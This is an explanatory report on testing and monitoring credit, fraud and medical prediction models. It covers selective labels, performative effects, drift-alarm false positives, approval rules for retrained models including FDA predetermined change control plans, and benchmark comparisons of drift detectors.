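The bank sees outcomes only for the loans it grants, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them.

Suppose 100 of the bank's applicants would default if they got a loan, and the model rejects 70 of them. Its recall, the share of bad risks it catches, is 70%. But of these 100, the bank has outcome data only for the 30 it approved, so recall calculated from those data alone would be 0%.

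The missing outcomes also leave a wide range of possible default rates. If the bank approves 60% of applicants and 4% of those default, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2.4%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 42.4%, if none would have. Statisticians can narrow this range only by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer by assuming that past decisions depended only on recorded information and that applicants of every kind had some chance of approval. A bank that rejects everyone below a strict cutoff violates the second assumption.

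Loan officers can break the condition about recorded information. Suppose they approve some applicants with poor scores because of convincing business plans that never enter the database. The low-scoring applicants who get loans are then safer than those who don't, so an analyst who generalises from the approved applicants will underestimate the risk of the rest. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

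Lenders rarely have the data to measure the bias, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% missed payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. Testing models only on accepted borrowers gave AUC estimates that were typically off by about 0.12, a large error for models whose true AUC was about 0.80.

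Selective labels also hide one kind of mistake. If a group the bank always rejects becomes safer, perhaps because restaurant workers gain more secure contracts, the bank will never see this in its outcome data, because it doesn't lend to them. It will eventually see more defaults if a group it accepts becomes riskier.

### When the decision changes the outcome

The bank's own decisions partly cause some of the outcomes that do arrive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk. Researchers call predictions performative when acting on them changes the outcome.

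Suppose a group of borrowers would default at a rate of 5% if they paid the normal interest rate. The model wrongly predicts 9%, so the bank charges them more, and the larger instalments push their default rate up to 9%. The model then passes the calibration check because its prediction matches the outcome, even though the higher interest rate caused nearly half of the defaults.

A successful intervention can make correct predictions look inaccurate, as *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and the bank phones them and lets them postpone some instalments. Only four default. If the bank then lowers its predictions for such borrowers to 4%, it may stop phoning them, and their default rate will return to about 10%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024)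 calls this effect of an old model on its successor's training data "performative bias".

Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In simulations, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) greatly improved accuracy by letting a model account for the effects of its own predictions. But a model used to maximise accuracy may recommend too much or too little help, because steering people towards a predictable outcome can also make its predictions accurate.

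How much this matters depends on how the bank uses the score. If it charges every borrower the same rate and uses the score only to accept or refuse applicants, the model has little effect on whether accepted borrowers repay.

### Two false alarms a day

Monitors also go off when nothing has changed. Suppose the bank tests 200 inputs for drift every day, each at the 1% significance level. If nothing has drifted, it can still expect two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the inputs are independent, 87% of days will have at least one. If each false alarm took an hour to investigate, they would take up a large part of one employee's working year, and real alarms would be easy to overlook.

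The bank could reduce the false alarms to about one every hundred days by dividing the 1% threshold by 200, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. But an input would then have to shift about 1.6 times as far before the test had an even chance of detecting it.

Checking the same input repeatedly adds to the problem. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, ran a drift detector on simulated data with no drift, using a standard threshold for each check. Because each run included hundreds of checks or more, the detector raised a false alarm in 8 to 68% of runs, depending on how much past data it used. They could lower the rate to 5% by raising the threshold, but the right threshold depended on the length of the run, and a bank doesn't know in advance how long it will keep a model.

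In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express describe controlling false positives as "extremely challenging" when datasets are very large and labels don't arrive promptly. They propose adapting control charts, which factories have long used to decide when a machine needs attention. This can make alarms more efficient, but some drift provably leaves unlabelled data unchanged, so the charts can't detect it without labels.

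### What the remedies cost

Lenders can shorten the wait by tracking early signs of trouble. Suppose 3% of borrowers normally miss a payment within three months, and the change that doubles defaults also doubles this figure. The bank could detect the rise with about 260 loans, nine months before the default measure is complete. But it must also assume that early missed payments still predict defaults in the same way. A payment holiday could hide the early signs without preventing the defaults, and layoffs in the eighth month of a loan wouldn't affect payments in its first three months.

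The most direct remedy for selective labels is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. In the earlier example, approving one in ten of the 70 applicants that the model turned away would add seven defaulters to the 30 already in the data. Each of the seven represents ten rejected applicants, so the bank counts each of them ten times and gets the true recall of 70 out of 100. Without this weighting, the bank would wrongly calculate recall as 7 out of 37, or 19%.

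*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports that a digital lender in Nigeria did something similar, automatically approving 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score. Its first loans had limits between about $2.75 and $36, so each default cost it little. Suppose instead that a bank lends $5,000 to each of 100 rejected applicants, 20 of them default, and it loses $3,000 on each default. The bank has spent $60,000, less any interest from the others, to learn that the default rate in this group is probably between 13% and 29%. The borrowers who default are harmed too, since they end up with a debt and a damaged credit record.

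Small random samples give noisy estimates. In simulations by Prati and de Faria with a 10% sample of rejected cases, using only the known outcomes understated recall by 43 percentage points. Weighting the sampled cases removed nearly all the bias, but the estimates still varied by about 14 points from run to run. Filling in the missing outcomes with calibrated predictions made the estimates vary less, but on real card transactions with simulated delays, that method still understated recall by 14 points.

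Lenders can also look at how rejected applicants handle other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed the credit reports of US mortgage applicants, more than 90% of whom had some other loan or card. Checking other debts is cheaper than making bad loans, but someone who misses a credit-card payment might still pay the mortgage, and there is nothing to check for people with no other debts.

Reject inference, which means guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants and training on the guesses, has brought smaller gains. On Monedo's data, the best method tested by Kozodoi and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while assuming that every rejected applicant would default reduced it to 0.668. They had more success using guesses to evaluate a model, with a method that cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method needs a reasonable prior estimate of how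 risky the rejected applicants are, and concept drift can make that estimate wrong too.

Where people can judge the right answer themselves, the bank can pay them to label a sample. At three minutes each, 1,400 cases take 70 hours. Reviewers' errors matter a great deal when what they are looking for is rare. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and reviewers wrongly mark 2% of honest ones as fraud, about ten out of eleven payments they mark as fraud will be honest.

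Sequential tests address false alarms from repeated checking. A bank that runs an ordinary 5% test on fresh outcomes every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence bounds that remain valid however often the analyst checks. Their method raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible value of the current error rate is clearly above the highest plausible value at launch. These bounds are wider, so the bank needs more outcomes than it would for a single test at a fixed date.

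The method makes no assumption about the type of shift, but it still needs labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) replaces labels with a second model's estimates of the first model's errors. If default rates doubled but the input data stayed the same, a second model trained on earlier loans would estimate the same errors as before.

Causal assumptions allow stronger conclusions from the same data, but a wrong assumption can lead to a confident mistake. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) shows how to check calibration without new outcomes if the drift is pure label shift. In the doubled-default example, the inputs haven't changed, so a method that assumes label shift would still estimate the default rate at 4%. A bank should have a reason from outside the data for its assumption. For instance, input drift is at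 least plausible if the bank has just started advertising to students.

For performative predictions, *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) proposes predicting what would happen without the intervention. To check such predictions directly, the bank would have to withhold the phone call from some high-risk borrowers, who would then miss out on the help. Otherwise it must assume that borrowers who happened not to get a call are comparable with those who did. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses the same choice for a model that predicts hospital readmissions, and notes that monitoring criteria differ in how much data they need and how sensitive they are.

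### Which limits are older than machine learning

The doubled-default example applies equally to a logistic regression with four weights and to XGBoost, and the proof by Garg and colleagues covers classifiers of every kind. A default takes just as long to happen whichever model predicted it. Credit researchers were studying rejected applicants by the early 1990s, when lenders mostly used simple scorecards. These limits therefore do little to show that bank methods suit traditional models but fail for machine learning. They are a strong reason not to trust any model for long without checking outcomes.

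Machine-learning models tend to use more inputs, so monitoring them produces more false alarms. A bank that tests four inputs a day at the 1% level gets a false alarm about every 25 days. Monedo's data had 2,409 inputs, which would produce about 24 false alarms a day at the same level. Causal assumptions also become harder to defend as the number of inputs grows. A credit expert can argue about whether missed payments still mean what they meant last year, but nobody can do this for two thousand inputs.

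Selective labels can also do more damage to flexible models than to simpler ones. A decision tree can't extend a trend beyond the borrowers it was trained on, so XGBoost, which is built from trees, scores an applicant with twice the highest debt on record much like one at the maximum. A logistic regression at least extends the trend, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that it needs no correction for selective labels if past approvals depended only on inputs the model includes. They also found its probabilities better calibrated than XGBoost's, which matters for any method that estimates accuracy from predicted probabilities.

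A flexible model can become inaccurate for a small group while remaining accurate on average, and small groups take the longest to produce enough outcomes to reveal the problem. Some machine-learning systems get outcomes much sooner than any loan model does. For example, an online shop learns within minutes whether a customer clicked on a recommendation.

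## What approval means for a model that keeps being updated

An online shop can refit its model every night, and a bank might refit its loan model every month. The new version replaces one that somebody checked, so the firm has to decide whether the old approval still applies.

### Why approval covers one version

Validators test a particular set of weights. If the loan model has an AUC of 0.80 on borrowers held back from training, that result applies only to the version they tested, and nobody knows a refitted version's AUC until someone measures it.

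*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where regulators designed their approval processes for products that don't change, such as drugs. With a learning system, the regulator can either approve only the submitted version, which may go out of date, or allow the system to keep learning. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about medical agents that change themselves after launch.

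Allowing a system to keep learning means approving an update procedure instead of a model. The procedure sets out which data go into each refit and which tests a new version must pass. Even if everyone follows it, a procedure that works well for one update can work badly over a series of fifty.

### Small losses that add up

No test can prove that a new model is exactly as good as the old one, because every measurement has some error. Approvers therefore often accept a new version if it is worse by no more than a set margin. If the bank allows a loss of up to 0.01 AUC per update and compares each version only with the one before, ten updates could take the loan model from 0.80 to 0.70. Breck and colleagues meant their second, looser limit to catch this gradual decline. Drug researchers call it bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved.

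In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. A new version was acceptable if at least one measure was higher than the reference model's and neither was more than 5 percentage points lower.

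In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each proposal is acceptable compared with the current version, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved. In a third, the manufacturer refitted a logistic regression as more data came in. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model, averaged over 50 runs.

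| Approval rule | Proposals slowly worsen | Proposals rise, then fluctuate | Refits on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

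Comparing each proposed update only with the last approved version led to a loss of about 7 points when the proposals were slowly getting worse. Comparing only with the original prevented that loss, but it allowed updates that undid earlier improvements. When the proposals fluctuated, this rule approved about 42 updates and finished 5 points below the rules that took later versions into account. A good rule therefore needs to compare updates with both the original and at least one later version.

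The last rule in the table is one of two that Feng and colleagues designed. It compares each proposal with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of fifteen rounds. Each test uses up some of that allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If the allowance is spread evenly over fifteen proposals, each test has about a 1.3% chance of approving a bad model, compared with 5% under the simpler rules. Their other rule adds to the allowance whenever a new version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

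A cautious approval rule delays good updates as well as bad ones. In the simulation with growing data, every rule that allowed updates ended at nearly the same sensitivity. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92% for the rule that approved everything and 82.5% for the rule with the error limit, so patients under the second rule would have had a noticeably worse test in the meantime.

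How much a bank should worry about bio-creep depends on how it produces new versions of its model. Feng and colleagues designed the worsening proposals to cause bio-creep. In their more realistic simulation, where proposals fluctuated, comparing each proposal with the last version did slightly better than any other rule. A bank that refits the same model on more data will usually propose something at least as good. Creep is more likely if the bank keeps replacing inputs with cheaper ones or simplifying the model to save money, because each such change tends to reduce accuracy slightly.

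The guarantees also fail when the world changes in ways that alter which model is better. Feng and colleagues simulated this with proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. Under the rule with the error limit, sensitivity averaged 68.7% over the period, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) aims to design rules for shifting data, because the earlier error guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. This is a problem for banks, which often retrain models because borrowers have changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic rule handle the updates in between.

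### Using the same test data again

Suppose the bank's analysts build 20 versions of the loan model, all with the same true AUC as the current model, 0.80, and measure each one with a standard error of 0.01. The largest of 20 independent random errors averages about 1.87 standard errors, so the best version will appear to have an AUC of about 0.819, and the apparent gain of 0.019 will be entirely measurement error. If all 20 versions had a true AUC 0.01 lower than the current model's, the best would still look about 0.009 better.

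The true exaggeration is usually smaller, because similar models tested on the same borrowers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration would halve to about 0.009, which is still nearly all of a 0.01 margin.

Test scores can become even more misleading if analysts use earlier results to build later versions. Suppose an analyst flips a coin to guess whether each of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and repeats this to get 101 sets of guesses. The best set will be right about 54% of the time by luck. But if the analyst reverses every set that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 101, the vote will be right about 60% of the time on those borrowers and half the time on new ones. An honest team does a milder version of this when it keeps whichever changes raise the test score.

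The simplest remedy is to test each version on new data, as Feng and colleagues assumed in their policies. The label delay makes this slow and expensive for a lender.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2015, the reusable holdout. Analysts never see the held-back data. They submit a model to software that compares the model's scores on the training data and the held-back data. If the two scores are close, the software reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-back score with random noise added. For example, if a model scores 0.81 in training and 0.80 on the held-back borrowers, the software reports 0.81, so the analyst learns almost nothing about those borrowers that could help in tuning the next version. If a model scores 0.90 in training and 0.80 on the held-back data, the software reports a score near 0.80, which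 exposes the overfitting.

The software can give only a limited number of answers of the second kind before the bank needs new data, and the noise makes small improvements harder to see. Feng and colleagues also point out that these methods can't evaluate a model that uses inputs nobody had measured before. If the bank wants to add spending data from applicants' current accounts, for example, it can't test the new model on its old test set, which has no such data. The data on the held-back borrowers also gets older, so a score that was safe from overfitting could still be misleading about this year's applicants.

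### How an update discards a clean record

Some failures are serious enough that a bank wants strong evidence that they almost never happen. Suppose the failure is approving a loan that any loan officer would see was unaffordable. If this happens in a proportion p of applications, the chance of seeing none in n independent applications is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the bank needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

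n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of one in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 applications without a failure. If it sees one failure, it needs about 47,000 applications in total.

In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, for example, 3/p comes to three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

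The loan model's target is achievable by comparison, since a bank with 10,000 applications a month could meet it in three months with one fixed version. If the bank retrains the model every month, though, each version handles only 10,000 applications. Even if a version has no failures, that shows only that its failure rate is probably below three in 10,000, and the bank would have no better evidence about any single version after ten years of running the system.

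A reviewer can sometimes argue that most of the old record still counts after a small edit to ordinary software, but not after a model is retrained. The bank can still recover much of that evidence by running the old 30,000 applications through the new model and reviewing the decisions that differ. If only 40 decisions differ, loan officers can review them in a day or two.

Replay is a weaker test if next month's applications differ from the old ones, and it stops being an independent test if analysts repeatedly use the old applications to fix the model. It also works best for failures that a person can recognise from the application and the decision, and defaults can't be recognised that way.

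### Approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed the update problem most directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, stating how it intends to change the device and test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress gave the plans an explicit basis in law in December 2022.

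FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) details the plan's three parts. The first, the *description of modifications*, lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of scanner. The manufacturer must say how often it expects to make them, whether a person or the software will put them into effect, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Changes must stay within the device's intended use.

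The *modification protocol* covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of each update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks beforehand and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Feng and colleagues' simulations support using both comparisons. FDA wants developers kept away from the test data, and it asks manufacturers that plan to reuse the data what will stop developers from learning too much about it. A version that fails its tests for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve must not go into use. FDA also suggests criteria for rolling back an update.

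The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change. It then does the same for all the changes together, because two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained model that reduces false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. In a second scenario, the manufacturer notices that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Advertising that ability would require a new submission, because the plan included no method for testing such predictions.

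The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal. These rules are a much stronger deterrent than anything in the current US bank guidance.

The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025, and it has the same three parts (FDA, 2025). The agency has also drafted guidance that would extend such plans to medical devices generally. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how other regulators could adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

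The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year. One open problem is who should evaluate an update, since developers increasingly use a language model to judge another model's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance on change plans sets no standards for validating such a judge, and that the discussion paper doesn't say what evidence is enough when a judge has selected the update. It proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change.

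### How the plans have worked so far

Most devices are still authorised without a plan. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Just over half of those 28 were in radiology. The count doesn't show how many manufacturers have made an update under a plan, or whether devices with plans have fewer recalls.

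One published update is to Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The original version used only the scan. The new one adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the original version if any of these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

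The new version detected 37 of the 83, three more than the original, and wrongly flagged three fewer of the other 217. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the plan required only that sensitivity and specificity be no more than 10 percentage points below the original's. The update passed that test easily. The update also had to meet the minimum standards set for the original device.

This is a reasonable example of the process working. The manufacturer specified the change and margin beforehand, and the comparison was fair to both versions. Still, 10 points is a wide margin for a test that originally detected only 41% of cases. The same 300 patients had been used to validate the original version, and their records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them once probably did little harm, but a tenth update tested on the same patients would be much less convincing. The researchers' affiliations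 include IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, so independent results would be valuable.

### What a bank or insurer could borrow

A bank could write a similar plan for its loan model now, since neither the US guidance nor Canada's E-23 specifies which retrained models need a full review. The validators would approve the plan once and check that the modelling team followed it. It might look like this:

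| Part of the plan | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Monthly refits on the last three years of completed loans, with the same inputs and type of model |
| Test data | A random tenth of completed loans, which the modelling team never sees |
| Pass marks | AUC at least 0.78, and no more than 0.01 below either the original version or the last one; actual defaults within a fifth of the number predicted |
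| Release | A week of shadow running, then a return to the old version if the approval rate moves by more than 5 points |
| Combined effects | A yearly review of how all the refits together have affected students and other small groups |

The minimum AUC is needed because the original model becomes easier to match as it ages. If its AUC on current borrowers has fallen to 0.72, a new version with an AUC of 0.72 would match it and still be a poor model. The yearly review serves the purpose Feng and colleagues intended for their periodic expert analysis.

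This plan would let validators spend their time on the procedure and on unusual refits, instead of repeating a full review every month. It would also give them a definite reason to block a version that failed. But the bank would both write the plan and judge it, whereas a device manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA. A lending manager who wanted a failed version released could press the validators to loosen the pass marks, so changes to the plan should need senior approval.

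A doctor can often establish a patient's diagnosis within months, but the bank must wait longer to learn whether its borrowers default. Its tests can therefore show only that a refitted model is no worse than the previous one on last year's borrowers, and it has to rely on monitoring for this year's.

A plan of this kind could add tests to the change policy that European supervisors already approve for an insurer's capital model. For pricing, a US state could approve a range for a rating factor instead of a single value, such as 1.4 to 1.6 for young drivers, and let insurers adjust the factor within that range at each monthly refit. State law would have to permit this, and drivers would lose some of the price stability that filing gives them.

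A plan cannot list changes that nobody expects. If the income supplier switches to yearly figures, or a vendor updates the language model that reads bank statements, the system changes without anyone at the bank proposing an update, so the plan's tests may not run.

A planned refit can also change behaviour that the tests don't measure. Suppose restaurant owners are 0.2% of applicants, so a test set of 5,000 contains about ten, and the current model approves six of them. If a refit rejects all ten, only six decisions in 5,000 change, and the AUC will probably stay within its margin. But with 120,000 applications a year, the bank would reject about 144 restaurant owners whom the current model would have approved. If a group makes up one in 10,000 applicants, the test set has a 61% chance of containing nobody from it.

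Reviewing the reversed decisions from the shadow run helps here, since six rejected restaurant owners are easier to spot in a list than in an average. But staff can review decisions only for people who apply during the shadow run, so if a refit treats some rare kind of applicant badly, the problem could stay hidden until one of them applies.

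## Controlled experiments on tests and drift alarms

A bank usually doesn't know when it has missed a fault in its loan model. Researchers get around this by changing the data at a known point, or damaging a model in a known way, and counting how often a check detects the change. The results are only as realistic as the changes they choose, but they allow a fair comparison between methods.

### How much data a drift alarm needs

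Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. They added noise, rotated images or removed examples of one category, then tested whether various methods could tell the new images from the old. The best method, which applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the model's predicted probabilities, detected 19% of the changes when given 10 new images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000.

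The size of the change mattered as much as the amount of data. With 100 images, the method detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. Of these changes, removing examples of one category is the most like students disappearing from a bank's applicants. The method detected it only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

Lenders work with tabular data instead of images. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested the PSI on a table of about 30,000 census records with 14 inputs. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same records, so every alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, about 12 days with 150, 1.6 days with 200, and none with 300 or more. With ten bands and 50 records, random variation alone gives each input an average PSI of about 0.18, so at least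 one of 14 inputs will nearly always exceed 0.2.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size. That rate looks too low, because fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh's counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the software probably applied the correction both times.

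Singh then raised the ages in the records gradually over ten days, with 200 records a day.

| Final rise in age | PSI: days with an alarm | PSI: first alarm | Kolmogorov–Smirnov: days with an alarm | Kolmogorov–Smirnov: first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | Day 5.2 | 30% | Day 7.4 |
| 10 years | 66% | Day 3.6 | 68% | Day 4.2 |
| 20 years | 84% | Day 2.6 | 90% | Day 2.0 |

Both methods did reasonably well. Maximum mean discrepancy, a more elaborate test that compares all the inputs at once, never raised an alarm at its default settings, even for the 20-year rise. A bank that installed it without trying it on a known change could take the lack of alarms to mean that its data hadn't changed. The experiment used one dataset and changed one input, and it didn't measure whether any model's predictions got worse.

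### Detectors that watch a model's errors

Other detectors monitor a model's mistakes, so they need the true outcomes. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity and weather records. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change.

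To create pure concept drift, they gave every case in a chosen category a different label. For another type of change, they rearranged the input columns, as if a data supplier had sent a file with income and debt swapped. The table shows results for five of the detectors when the changes were gradual. Recall is the share of changes detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

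| Detector | What it watches | Relabelled: recall | Relabelled: precision | Rearranged: recall | Rearranged: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 59% | 23% | 87% | 33% |
| STEPD | Errors | 54% | 23% | 84% | 33% |
| ADWIN | Errors | 27% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| GMA | Errors | 100% | 8% | 100% | 7% |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0% | 0% | 76% | 66% |

ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs, so it could not detect the relabelling. It was by far the most precise at detecting rearranged columns, and its recall rose to 96% when the rearrangement was sudden. A bank worried about broken data feeds should therefore monitor its inputs.

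GMA's perfect recall is of little use because more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. SEED and STEPD had the best balance between recall and false alarms, but about three in four of their alarms for relabelling were still false. Sudden changes were generally easier to detect. ADWIN, for example, caught 55% of sudden rearrangements.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The detectors received each outcome immediately after the prediction, whereas a lender waits months for it. Shuffling the data also removed seasonal and other regular cycles, which would probably cause more false alarms in real lending data.

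A detector's performance also depends on the model it monitors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran DDM, a common detector, on simulated data with gradual drift. It raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 cases when monitoring a naive Bayes model and about once every 1,400 when monitoring a decision tree on the same data. Of the three detectors tested this way, DDM had the best overall score with naive Bayes and the worst with the decision tree. In the main benchmark, which covered ten detectors and 16 datasets, no detector was best on every measure.

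Cerqueira and colleagues reported that detectors ranked largely the same across five learning methods. Their figures support this for SEED and STEPD, but much less for some other detectors. The Page–Hinkley detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 with one learning method to 0.78 with another. A bank would be unwise to choose a detector from a published ranking without testing it on its own model.

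### Whether an alarm means the model is worse

A drift alarm can correctly report a change that does not matter. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of 100 objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their method correctly reported a change, but the model was no less accurate. They also got an alarm when they compared the official training and test sets of a handwritten-digit dataset, which are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this difference did no apparent harm.

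They proposed a way to find out whether a change is harmful. A second model learns to distinguish new cases from old ones, people label the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and the analyst measures the original model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful changes from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The method would suit an insurer that uses a model to assess photographs of damaged cars. For the loan model, the second model could pick out unfamiliar applicants, but nobody could label them until their loans had run for a year.

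Acting on every drift alarm can make a model less accurate. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) reports experiments in which software reset the model after each alarm. More false alarms were associated with more prediction errors in 26 configurations and with fewer errors in only two. Unnecessary resets did the most harm when the real drift was mild, presumably because each one discarded what the model had learned from data that were still useful.

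Some systems may be better off without drift alarms. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) describes an experiment by Albert Bifet in which rebuilding a model each time a set number of cases had arrived gave better predictions than any of the drift detectors tested. A fixed schedule may suit an online shop that can refit its model easily. A bank has to check each refit, so it has more reason to want an alarm that signals when a refit is worthwhile.

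### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how long a model stays accurate without retraining. They trained four kinds of model on a year of data from each of 32 datasets, then tested them on data from later dates. They repeated this thousands of times with random starting dates and delays. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% became less accurate with age.

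That number is easy to misinterpret. Eleven of the datasets were share prices and 15 were flight delays at American airports, so many of the 128 results probably reflect the same few events. The paper also measures error relative to its starting level, which can make a modest loss look large. If a model initially explains 90% of the variation in outcomes and its squared error doubles, it still explains 80%, whereas a model that initially explains 70% would drop to 40%.

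Models built from decision trees can't extend a trend, so their errors grow when a share price climbs beyond the range in the training data. A loan-default model can't fail in this way because a default either happens or doesn't. An insurer's model of claims costs could have the same problem as the share-price model if repair costs rise beyond anything in its training data.

In other respects the design probably understates the danger. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes and used only models that predicted well at the start. A lender going through a recession would face worse conditions.

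The individual patterns are more useful to a validator than the 91% figure. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which a monitor that tracks only the average could miss. In a linear model of hospital waiting times, a patient's age could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on when the model was trained. A reviewer who had approved the effect of age in one version would have had no reason to assume it was the same in the next.

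### The fraud model that lost its lead

Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, tested several models on 590,540 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Uddin split the data into training and test sets in two ways. One split was random, so both sets contained early and late transactions. The other, a form of back-testing, used the earliest 75% of transactions for training and the latest 25% for testing.

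| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, split by time |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences | 0.9205 | 0.8579 |
| XGBoost | 0.9021 | 0.9004 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.9289 | 0.8898 |

The LSTM's performance fell the most. Given one fraudulent and one honest payment, it ranked them in the wrong order about 8% of the time on the random split and 14% on the later data. XGBoost barely changed, and went from last of the three to first. A bank that validated its models only on a random sample would have passed over XGBoost, the best model on later data. The three loan-default models described in the opening section kept their order on later borrowers, so a bank can't tell whether the order will change without running the test.

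Uddin trained a separate version of the LSTM for each split instead of following one model through time, so the comparison doesn't prove that the LSTM deteriorated by that amount. A random split can also put payments from the same card in both the training and test data, which lets a model score well by recognising the card. Part of the fall may come from an inflated score on the random split. The case for testing on later data still holds, because the random split would be misleading either way.

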